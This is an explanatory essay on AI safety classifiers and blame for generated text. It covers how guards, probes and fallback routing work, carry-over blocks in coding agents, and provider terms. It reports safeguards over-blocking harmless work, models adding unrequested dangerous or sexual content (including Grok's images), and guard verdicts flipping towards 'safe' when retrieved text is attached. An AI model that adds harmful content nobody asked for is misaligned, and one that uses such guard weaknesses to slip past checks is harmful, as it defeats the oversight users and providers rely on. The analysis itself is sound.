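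The researchers also fixed much of the problem by switching off a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut, without retraining the whole guard. Across seven guards, the average failure rate on the same test fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, with almost no change in how well the guards classified ordinary replies.

This shortcut causes guards to miss harm, so it wouldn't add a flag to the novelist's account. The general-purpose graders that Hu and colleagues tested sometimes made the opposite mistake and flagged refusals for naming the thing they refused. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether a cheerful, cooperative tone makes a harmless reply look harmful. If it does, guards could wrongly flag fiction, because a model helping a novelist normally writes the scene without declining anything.

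Newer datasets may have a similar weakness. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model for finance, medicine and law. They had an older Mistral model write the compliant replies in its dataset and a newer Google model write the refusals. The two models probably differ in vocabulary and layout as well as caution, so a guard could learn to recognise which model wrote a reply instead of whether the reply is dangerous. Nobody appears to have tested ExpGuard for this.

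### One verdict for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits high-school chemistry, for instance, but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. Some designers have moved away from judging inputs and outputs separately, but with two classifiers Anthropic could at least see which one had triggered a block.

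A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with the request. Judging replies alone had been less secure because some replies look harmless without the request. In adversarial testing, the new design had about half as many serious failures per thousand queries as the older one.

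The exchange classifier first scores the prompt by itself. As the model writes, the classifier scores the prompt together with the reply so far, and it can stop the reply at any point. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a similar approach that gives a single yes-or-no verdict on the user's query and the partial reply at the end of each sentence.

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the final version of Anthropic's classifier system has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed. If the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the second classifier's. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation.

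The basic formula for the probe is:

p(harmful exchange) = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

The symbol ψₜ stands for the main model's activations at token t, the internal numbers it computes while processing that token. The probe multiplies each activation by its learned weight from the list W, adds up the results and adds b, a learned constant. The function σ converts the total into a probability. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88.

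A single token can produce a misleadingly high total. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the totals over the latest 16 tokens. If zₜ is the total at token t, the averaged score is:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Suppose the word "poisoned" in the novelist's scene scores 8 and each of the 15 tokens before it scores −4. By itself, the word would have a harm probability above 0.99, but the average over all 16 tokens is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04. If the supervisor then explains his method and 16 tokens in a row score 2, the probability rises to 0.88. In live use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and needs to store only one number.

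The activations at any token in the reply can also reflect the text before it, including the prompt. A high score in the middle of the supervisor's speech may therefore result partly from the novelist's request, and the probe doesn't score each participant separately.

Each training example also has a single label for whether the prompt and reply together contain harmful content, so the labels don't separate the user from the model. A user might demand a recipe for a chemical weapon, and the model provides it. A novelist might ask for a tense scene, and the model adds the recipe. Or a user might paste in the recipe, and the model translates it. All three exchanges could have the same label, so the classifier learns to detect dangerous exchanges without identifying who is responsible.

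Labelling whole exchanges also causes a problem in training. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraphs before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because half the examples with that opening are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its averaged score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can rate the opening harmless while adding almost nothing to its training loss.

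The probe's scores might therefore stay low while the young chemist walks through the laboratory and rise when her supervisor starts to explain. That would help a reviewer find the dangerous passage, but it wouldn't show whether the novelist had asked for it.

The timing of a flag only partly shows whose text caused it. If the classifier fires before the model starts its reply, that reply can't have caused the flag, although the prompt may include the model's earlier replies. If it fires partway through the scene, the new text presumably raised the score. But the same would happen if the novelist had asked for the procedure in words too mild to trigger the first check.

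Anthropic's published flag rates are low. Sharma and colleagues reported that their system increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for the two-stage system in a month-long trial that began in December 2025 and used real traffic. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would flag about 500.

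Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% overstates the effect of the change in design. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older two-classifier design. Compared with that, the new system reduced flags by about a third. A single exchange classifier without the probe had an even lower rate, 0.038%, but needed far more compute.

These figures are not error rates, because they include correct flags on people who were seeking weapons information. They are also averages over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry. The researchers note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a thriller writer who sets scenes in laboratories may be more likely to be flagged than the average user.

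### The novelist's scene under four designs

These systems concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they might not cover an ordinary domestic poisoning. Suppose that they do cover the supervisor's poison and that his steps would work. The table shows the likely results, if each safeguard works as intended, for the novelist's actual request and for the version in which she adds "make the chemistry real enough to follow".

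| Safeguard | Record for her actual request | Record if she asks for realistic chemistry | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No flag | Possibly a flag on the request | What the model will write |
| Output filter | A flag on the scene | The same flag | Whether she asked for the procedure |
| Role-separated guard | User safe, assistant unsafe | Possibly both unsafe | Why the model added a procedure that she didn't request |
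| Exchange classifier | One flag on the exchange, partway through the scene | One flag on the exchange, possibly before the scene begins | Whether she or the model introduced the danger |

The role-separated guard comes closest to clearing the novelist, but only if the provider keeps both ratings. If the provider's log records only that the conversation was unsafe, her entry will look the same as that of someone who asked for the recipe.

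## How flagged text in the history affects later turns

A flagged passage can trigger further checks for as long as it stays in the conversation, so the service may block later messages that are harmless. For example, after a safeguard stops a novelist's poisoning scene, the service may also block her next request, "Describe the corridor outside the laboratory."

### How one flag leads to another

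Suppose she uses a writing app that a developer has built on Claude.

1. The model writes part of the supervisor's speech, and an output filter stops the reply.
2. The app saves the unfinished scene in the conversation.
3. The novelist asks for the corridor, and the app resends the whole conversation, including the unfinished scene, with her new message.
4. A check on incoming text reads all of it, finds the speech and blocks the request.

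By the third step, the model's own text has become part of the input. A log that recorded only which filter fired would show one output flag and one input flag. The input flag would seem to come from something the novelist wrote, though she typed only six words about a corridor. Even if she then asked about the weather, the input filter could fire again because the model's text would still be in the history.

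Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation when a response is stopped with a refusal, and warns that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". Developers can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, so an app that copied it would also drop any earlier chapters from the conversation. Changing only the turn that caused the refusal requires finding it, and the policy area named in the refusal doesn't identify it.

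The app could have avoided the second step by discarding the partial output, as Anthropic advises. It would then have sent only the novelist's original request and the corridor message, neither of which contains chemistry. But this works only if the output filter fires. Two classifiers can score the same text differently, so a passage could pass the output filter, be saved by the app as a finished reply, and trigger the input filter a turn later.

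Checking the history is useful because the latest message can look harmless on its own. If the novelist had typed "continue", the model might have gone on with the poison instructions, and a check of that word alone would have found nothing wrong. But a check that flags the old speech blocks the corridor request as well as "continue", even though answering the corridor request would add nothing to the procedure. Llama Guard assesses only the latest message, which should reduce carry-over, but it still has to work out from context what "continue" refers to.

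### Text the user never typed

The model's earlier replies are only one source of text that can get a harmless message blocked. The checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover memory, search results and files, just as they do on the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. On all these models, the checks also cover content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services.

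Some of these sources could cause trouble for longer than others. A search result normally stays in the conversation where the model found it, so the novelist could avoid it by starting a new chat, but a memory note can carry over. If the memory software condensed her thriller to "user is working on an undetectable poison", every new conversation could begin with that sentence in the input.

The developer's instructions can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic has a classifier for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in a structured answer as a common cause of these refusals and notes that the wording may be in a system prompt or tool description. A user could ask an app for a recipe and get a refusal because the developer added that field.

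Even harmless documents can change a guard model's verdict. Many services search a collection of documents and attach the results to the user's question before the model answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) attached five Wikipedia passages, chosen by keyword search, to each of 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open OpenAI models instructed to act as guards judged every query with and without the passages. The passages didn't make any query more or less harmful, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

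The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 safe queries from test sets designed to catch overcautious systems. These are the average results when the guards judged queries.

| | Harmful queries | Safe queries |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when passages were added | 10.9% | About 14% |
| Share of those changes that went from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |

A change from right to wrong means that the guard either stopped catching a harmful query or started flagging a safe one. Combining the averages gives a rough estimate of five wrong flags added and nine removed for every 100 safe queries. The encyclopedia text tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which helped users with innocent questions but also made the guard miss some dangerous ones.

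Adding the passages to the query also changed the verdicts of guards that judged replies. Eight language models wrote 54,179 replies to the harmful queries, and 8.4% of the verdicts on those replies changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong.

A single passage caused much of the instability, and adding more had a modest effect. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents made all five change their judgments less often on replies, but only three on queries. On queries, it also raised the share of changes that were wrong for four of the five guards. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced changes by about half a percentage point for queries and 1.5 points for replies.

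None of the added passages contained flagged material, so the study doesn't measure carry-over. It does show that the surrounding text can change a guard's verdict on the same words. A poison procedure in the history might push verdicts the other way, towards "unsafe", but the researchers didn't test that.

### Fallback in Anthropic's apps

In a fallback, Anthropic's apps rerun the blocked request in the same conversation. The topic and the model the user had selected determine which model answers.

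| Flagged topic | From a Fable model | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Higher-risk biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of the most advanced language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

If the novelist had been using a Fable model in Claude's own app, Opus 5 would probably have taken over her scene. The model picker then stays on Opus, so Opus 5 would write the corridor and every later chapter in that chat unless she switched back.

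Anthropic warns that switching back may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the previous message first. This makes sense when the user's own words caused the flag. The novelist's request was harmless, so rewording it would help mainly if the edit also replaced the flagged reply.

The user can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and she can either edit her message or send it unchanged to the less capable model. That model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

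### Partial replies on the API

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to turn on fallback themselves. They can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each topic or choose up to three models, which the API tries in order. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers fallback, so an overloaded server doesn't. If every model declines, the developer receives the last refusal. If the fallback model is too busy, the developer receives the refusal that came before it.

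If the app streams its replies, the fallback model continues the novelist's half-finished scene from the partial text, without access to the first model's reasoning or tool calls. The API inserts a marker where the first model stopped. But the label at the start of the stream names only the first model, so software that reads nothing else will credit the whole scene to it.

If the app doesn't stream, the API leaves out the partial scene and the fallback model starts again without it. The finished reply looks as if the first model had declined before writing anything, although the usage record still counts the words the first model produced.

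On the next turn, the developer's software has to send the reply back as part of the history. Anthropic specifies what to include.

| Part of the reply | On the next turn |
|---|---|
| The marker between the two models | Keep in exactly the same place |
| Text from either model | Keep |
| Anything after the last marker | Keep |
| Reasoning from before the last marker, and a block type called "connector_text" | Drop |
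| A call to one of the developer's own tools from before the last marker | Drop |
| A call to a tool on Anthropic's servers from before the last marker | Keep if its result is there, otherwise drop |

These rules keep the history in a form the API can accept. For instance, the API uses the marker's position to validate the reasoning on either side of it. But the rules don't remove the text that caused the flag. With streaming, the start of the supervisor's speech goes back to Anthropic with every later message. Without streaming, the history contains only the second model's scene, which may never mention how the supervisor made the poison. Two novelists could therefore make the same request and get the same flag, but only one would keep sending the dangerous passage, because of a technical setting neither of them chose.

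### Where later messages go

After a conversation falls back, the API sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if those requests also have fallback switched on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Without it, the first model would probably decline again on every turn, and the developer might have to pay for some of those attempts.

To recognise the conversation, the API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash of the conversation so far. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small edit to the text normally changes the code. Editing an earlier message should therefore break the match and send the conversation back to the first model. Anthropic doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose, and the record applies only within the developer's organisation.

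Suppose the novelist's app streams its replies and has fallback switched on. At nine in the evening, a Fable model's safeguard stops her scene and Opus 5 finishes it. Ten minutes later she asks for the corridor, and the request goes directly to Opus 5 with no new refusal. The next morning she asks for a description of breakfast. The routing record has expired, so the Fable model's safeguards check the whole conversation, including the flagged speech, and may trigger a second refusal even though her new message is only about breakfast.

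The corridor reply would carry no fallback marker, because no model declined that turn. A developer who wants to know how often the safeguards fired should count refusals rather than replies from the fallback model. Anthropic also describes the routing as best-effort, so requests may go to the first model again at any time.

### Why coding agents are more exposed

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, run commands and change code. In a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user might type only "fix the failing test". The model's input also includes the system prompt, tool descriptions, the project's standing instructions, file contents and command output, so the user's four words may be a tiny share of it.

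The agent also sends the model's output back as input without waiting for the user. Each time the model calls a tool, the software runs it and sends back the result with the conversation so far, so one instruction can lead to dozens of requests. If the model writes a comment explaining a security hole while repairing the code, the next request sends that comment back to the safeguards, perhaps seconds later.

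Some agents divide work among subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own tasks, so a single user message can produce several refusals. On Anthropic's API, the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so developers have to configure it for each subagent. hyrax.dev's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance that only the subagent that hits a refusal switches to Opus, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. Different models may therefore write different parts of one program.

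According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, the policy check evaluates the full conversation, so a new message in the same session "usually re-triggers the same refusal". Closing the program and reopening the session doesn't help, because the saved transcript still contains the flagged text. Anthropic recommends rewinding to before the turn that caused the refusal or, if the user can't identify that turn, starting a new conversation. A different model may accept the same conversation, because policy checks vary by model.

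If an output filter stops a reply very early, Claude Code automatically resends the request once. It shows an error only if the filter stops the second reply too, so the user may never know about the first block.

### Reports of sessions that stayed blocked

Users complained publicly about this behaviour throughout the spring of 2026. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker, who works on software exploits, had tried to resume several sessions in Claude Code and got the same error every time. Other users found that Claude Code rejected simple follow-up messages because of earlier material, so they had to start again. Anthropic's error guide explains these cases well. The original flags may have been correct under Anthropic's rules, since the safeguards cover exploit development, but the follow-up messages could still be harmless.

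*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), by an independent user, collects similar complaints from GitHub, where people report faults in Claude Code. In one, the trigger was apparently a 17,000-line blocklist in a tool's output, which the agent had displayed during routine system administration. Another concerned someone installing software on circuit boards. Two described sessions in which a first block led to blocks on everything afterwards, even "ok". The collection also cites a rise from two or three reports a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026, though growth in the number of users could account for part of that.

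The author argues that security terms accumulate during a session until an innocent sentence pushes the total over the threshold. Anthropic's documentation confirms only that the check reads the whole conversation, and a single passage that triggers the check every time would produce the same pattern. The theory also fits a later wave of reports poorly. In *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, the same author describes blocks in June on ordinary code edits and insists that vocabulary was not the cause.

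Users of Cursor, another coding tool that offers Claude models, had similar problems. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a user described asking the model to find and repair files with garbled characters. The model found more than 160, labelled them "CRITICAL" and had started repairing them when Anthropic's safeguards blocked it. The model chose that alarming label itself, but there is no evidence that the label caused the block, and garbled text can also look like deliberately disguised code. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another user reported blocks on requests as simple as changing a setting from true to false, and said the blocks became more frequent when the same prompt was repeated. Carry-over could explain this if the repetitions were in one conversation, but the user didn't say whether they were.

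On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, wrote on GitHub that Claude Code was switching to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session. These included a session "whose only user input is the word hello!" (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Famulare said the agent had not read any files or called any tools, so no earlier reply or search result could have been responsible.

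That left the text Claude Code sends with every request. According to hyrax.dev, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the names of the data services he had connected. One name included the words "Global Burden of Disease", which a biology classifier might treat as a warning sign. His conclusion is plausible but still an inference. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* nevertheless states as fact that a user's own configuration can trigger fallback on the first message.

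Tool names may not be the whole explanation. A second report, *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), describes a developer who typed "hi" on the same day. Fable 5 returned a greeting, and then the safeguard fired and moved the conversation to Opus 4.8. Several other users reportedly reproduced the problem. Unless they all had disease databases connected, the cause was probably more general, such as a classifier that was too sensitive to Claude Code's standard instructions. Before these complaints, Anthropic had said that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Afterwards, Claburn reports, a spokesperson acknowledged that the company had made them too strict.

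Claude Code now has a safe mode that starts a session with the user's customisations switched off. Anthropic recommends it for tracing refusals over the model's reasoning, and comparing safe mode with a normal session could also help in a case like Famulare's. If "hello!" passed in safe mode but failed in a normal session, the customisations would be the likely trigger.

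## Rules on who answers for generated text

Providers use the contracts users accept at sign-up to address who is responsible for text that triggers a safeguard. These contracts differ on whether users are responsible for the model's words as well as their own.

### What users agree to

Individual users are covered by OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for ChatGPT, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for Claude, and the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, for Grok. All three companies distinguish inputs from outputs. The last column below shows whether users must indemnify the company, that is, cover its costs if their use leads to a claim against it.

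| Company and date of terms | What the user is responsible for | Are outputs included? | Must individuals indemnify the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | "Content", defined as inputs and outputs | Yes | No, only businesses and organisations |
| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | "all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions" | Not in this clause | Yes, including for their use of outputs |
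| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | "User Content", defined as inputs and outputs, plus actions the user directs | Yes | Yes, except European consumers |

OpenAI's clause makes the novelist responsible for ensuring that the supervisor's speech doesn't break the law or OpenAI's terms, which she can't do before the model has written it. She can control what she does with the scene afterwards, and OpenAI separately requires users to evaluate outputs before using or sharing them. The clause would be reasonable if it covered only that later use, but its wording has no such limit.

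Anthropic's clause is better for the user because it leaves out outputs. The app will resend the scene as input on the next turn, but she hasn't "submitted" it in any ordinary sense. Anthropic also holds third parties responsible for the content they provide, so if the model had copied the poison method from a website, the site would presumably be responsible. But she is still responsible for all activity under her account, and the indemnity could make her pay for a claim about text she didn't request.

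Anthropic's rule on actions is stricter. The user is responsible for every action Claude takes for her, such as changing software. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent also saves a working exploit to a file. The exploit is an output, but saving it is probably an action, so the user could be responsible for a step she never requested.

SpaceXSI's terms place the most responsibility on users, who "accept liability" for outputs, while the company declares itself "not responsible" for them. An earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service*, also made users accept liability, but the same paragraph didn't include the company's disclaimer. The current terms also warn that AI is "probabilistic" and may produce offensive or objectionable material, so users accept liability for results the company can't fully predict.

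The Loyal Agents project compared the terms of four consumer AI products, including one from Google, and put all four in a category it calls "implicit risk allocation". In its entries for Claude and ChatGPT, this means the terms leave much of the risk with users and don't spell out whether the provider owes them a duty of loyalty. The project found that paying for a subscription made little difference.

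If the novelist uses a writing app, the app's developer has its own contract with the provider. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "responsible for all Input", which is narrower than the consumer wording. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, a developer must hold its users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the developer's own contract does, so the novelist could be bound by conditions set by a company she has never dealt with.

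### Whether a breach requires intent

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, mostly forbid using its services "for" particular purposes, such as weapons development, fraud or harassment. The novelist was using ChatGPT for a thriller, so on a natural reading she hasn't broken the weapons rule, even if the supervisor's method works. But OpenAI doesn't state that a breach requires intent, and some of its wording is broader. For example, it forbids using its services to "cause, enable, facilitate" the sexual exploitation of children, which could cover a result the user didn't want.

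SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, also mixes the two approaches. It prohibits "attempting to generate" illegal content. An attempt normally implies intent and would break the rule even if Grok refused. Other entries describe a result, such as "undressing or nudifying real persons". If Grok adds nudity that the user didn't ask for, as it did in Weatherbed's test with the Taylor Swift video, it is unclear whether the user has undressed anyone.

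Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users promise that submitting their inputs and directing Claude's actions will not violate the company's usage policy. A breach therefore depends on what the user did, though not necessarily on what she intended.

None of these rules clearly makes the mere presence of dangerous text a breach by the user, but none protects a user who didn't request it. The companies don't need to prove a breach before acting. OpenAI can suspend someone whose use "could cause risk or harm", SpaceXSI can do so "at our sole discretion" and without notice, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend access at any time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) includes the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors the company considers when choosing a penalty. Intent isn't among its examples, although OpenAI has said elsewhere that its human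 reviewers look for it.

Anthropic lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but it still uses material flagged for safety review. That exception doesn't distinguish between passages written by the user and those written by Claude.

### The dispute over Grok's images

In late December 2025, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Grok account posted thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of children, according to a legal scholar's article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

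On 2 January, India's technology ministry ordered X to remove the unlawful material. The next day, X's government affairs account said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Musk posted a similar warning. X said it permanently suspends accounts over illegal content. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X had not announced any changes to Grok. More than a week later, the legal scholar found it unclear whether X had acted against any users.

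X's comparison with uploading makes sense with regard to intent, because a person who asks Grok to undress a child wants an illegal image just as much as someone who uploads one. But an uploader already has the image, whereas Grok's users had an ordinary photograph, and the illegal image wouldn't have existed if xAI's model had refused to alter it. The Grok account also published the result.

X's terms, which govern Grok on X, take the same approach as its statement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the January 2026 version as making users responsible for "inputs, prompts, outputs". This could include images that users didn't request. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* mentions people who received pictures of minors in minimal clothing without having entered clearly sexual prompts. The article seems to rely on Grok's own account for this,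 so it is weak evidence that such cases occurred.

Regulators focused on the company. French officials referred cases to prosecutors, and India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, according to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable — but regulators aren't convinced*. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes fierce opposition in Indonesia and Malaysia. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, it reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. If those measures worked, X could have prevented at least some of the images without identifying any guilty users.

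Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X has met its duties under the Online Safety Act to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it on the service. A user's guilt doesn't remove those duties. In October, Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding on them, and kept the parts about illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

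As of October, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission has a separate investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Vergnolle calls the investigation a critical test of that law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026.

### The case for each side

Users choose what to request and what to do with the answer, which is the main reason to hold them responsible. A provider can read the transcript but can't see why someone wants the text, and the same poison procedure could help a safety inspector or a murderer. Users can also get dangerous material without asking for it directly, by typing "continue" or building a story that leads to it. If they answered only for explicit requests, they could escape responsibility by asking indirectly.

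But a provider's inability to see intent is a better reason to block text than to punish the user. If the provider can't tell the novelist from a poisoner posing as one, it can't be confident that she deserves a penalty.

Providers have far more control than users over what the model writes, because they train it, give it instructions and can filter its replies. The novelist can only choose the wording of her request. Mishra and colleagues found that models respond differently to the same words, so making users responsible for every output would punish some of them for their choice of service.

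Providers can't control every output through training, but users have even less control, and they can't test a model across millions of conversations or repair it. EU law already gives providers duties that don't depend on what any particular user did. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires extra risk analysis and testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

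None of this excuses people who ask for harmful material. Most of the harmful replies that Hu and colleagues collected followed harmful prompts. Someone who asks Grok to undress a child is responsible for the request, xAI is responsible for releasing a model that complied, and neither's responsibility reduces the other's.

It seems fairest to hold users responsible for what they request, what they deliberately steer the model towards and what they do with the result. The provider should answer for what the model adds. The novelist would then be responsible for the poison procedure if she had asked for realistic chemistry or published the steps knowing that they worked, but not if she had only received it.

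### Whom users blame

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, a service where people create and share chatbot characters. It found no clear consensus among users on whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting was responsible when a chatbot produced something unwanted. Some users complained that characters made a roleplay too sexual or violent, while many others wanted more such content.

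Character creators make blame harder to assign. A creator can write a character's personality and opening message, which may set the direction of a conversation before the user enters it. The researchers found that Character.AI's basic keyword filter checked creators' text inconsistently. They reported one character described as a "pedophile", and it was still available several months later. A user chatting with such a character could receive rule-breaking text because of a description she didn't write.

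Earlier studies summarised by Kieserman and colleagues suggest that blame depends on the setting. People may hold a company responsible when its customer service chatbot misbehaves, much as they would for poor service from staff. Users of Replika, an AI companion app, tended to blame its developers for friction in their relationships with the chatbot. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages in 2016, some people blamed the bot or the users who had provoked it.

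These findings describe opinions and don't show who caused any particular output. Reddit posts also come from people who chose to discuss the service, so they may not represent all its users. The study was mainly about what people wanted from these chatbots, rather than how they reacted to penalties for generated text.

### Rights to reasons and review

The EU's Digital Services Act and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give some flagged people a right to an explanation or a decision made by a human.

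| Rule | What the person can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A specific statement of reasons, including whether the provider used automation and how to challenge the decision | A hosting service restricts content or an account because of information the user provided |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint process in which software alone cannot make the decision | An online platform, other than a small company, makes such a decision |
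| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions and, in many cases, a right to human review | The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person |

A hosting service stores information that users provide, and an online platform also makes it available to the public. A social network like X does both, so a user suspended over a public post has a strong claim to be given reasons and access to a complaint process. A chatbot service whose conversations are private fits these definitions less well.

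Article 17 may also not help the novelist, because it concerns information provided by the user. A provider could argue that the model supplied the supervisor's speech and that she therefore has no right to a statement of reasons. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI or SpaceXSI, whose terms make her responsible for the same speech.

Anthropic takes the position in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the Act. The report's overview doesn't list them but describes blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. OpenAI's European transparency report cites Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms, so the company apparently accepts that some of its services qualify, though not necessarily private chats.

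The European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Outlook Business's *ChatGPT Enters EU's Tougher Digital Rulebook*. OpenAI got four months to comply with additional duties, such as reducing risks to minors and public security. Those duties concern the service as a whole and don't by themselves entitle a flagged user to a statement of reasons.

The GDPR applies more widely, covering AI services that handle the personal data of people in the EU whether or not they count as platforms. A single blocked scene is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22, but a ban from a tool that the novelist needs for her work might be. The article also doesn't apply if a person makes the decision after actually considering the case, rather than just approving the software's result. Where the law allows a fully automated decision because a contract requires it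 or the user has consented, she can still ask for human review and contest the outcome.

Outside Europe, users depend largely on what the provider offers. OpenAI "may" tell a penalised user its reasons. All three companies allow appeals against suspensions, though SpaceXSI's terms give only an email address for appeals.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise somewhat more. The company must act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends someone, and must normally try to give notice before closing an account. A September European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) says the company will make reasonable efforts, with some exceptions, to explain the removal of third-party content to the user who posted or owns it. That might help if Anthropic removed a chapter the novelist had uploaded, but it doesn't clearly cover a scene Claude wrote for her.

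## How flags become penalties on an account

A provider's terms may let it suspend an account, but the provider has to decide how many flags justify a suspension and whether a person should check them first. In 2021, the company behind a text adventure game left much of this process to software and banned some players for passages that the game's AI had written.

### AI Dungeon in 2021

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types an action or a line of dialogue, and a language model writes what happens next. The game first used a model that OpenAI released openly, and in July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but made an exception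 for Latitude.

Some players soon complained that the model introduced sexual themes without encouragement, for example when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Others reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words.

In early 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were typing words that led it to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude later published an apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, which gives a different account of the start. In it, Latitude noticed that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid them, which Latitude supported. But Latitude had to either build its own filter very quickly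 or adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It believed there was a real risk of a shutdown.

Latitude rushed out its own filter. Some players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. The first version also banned players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes.

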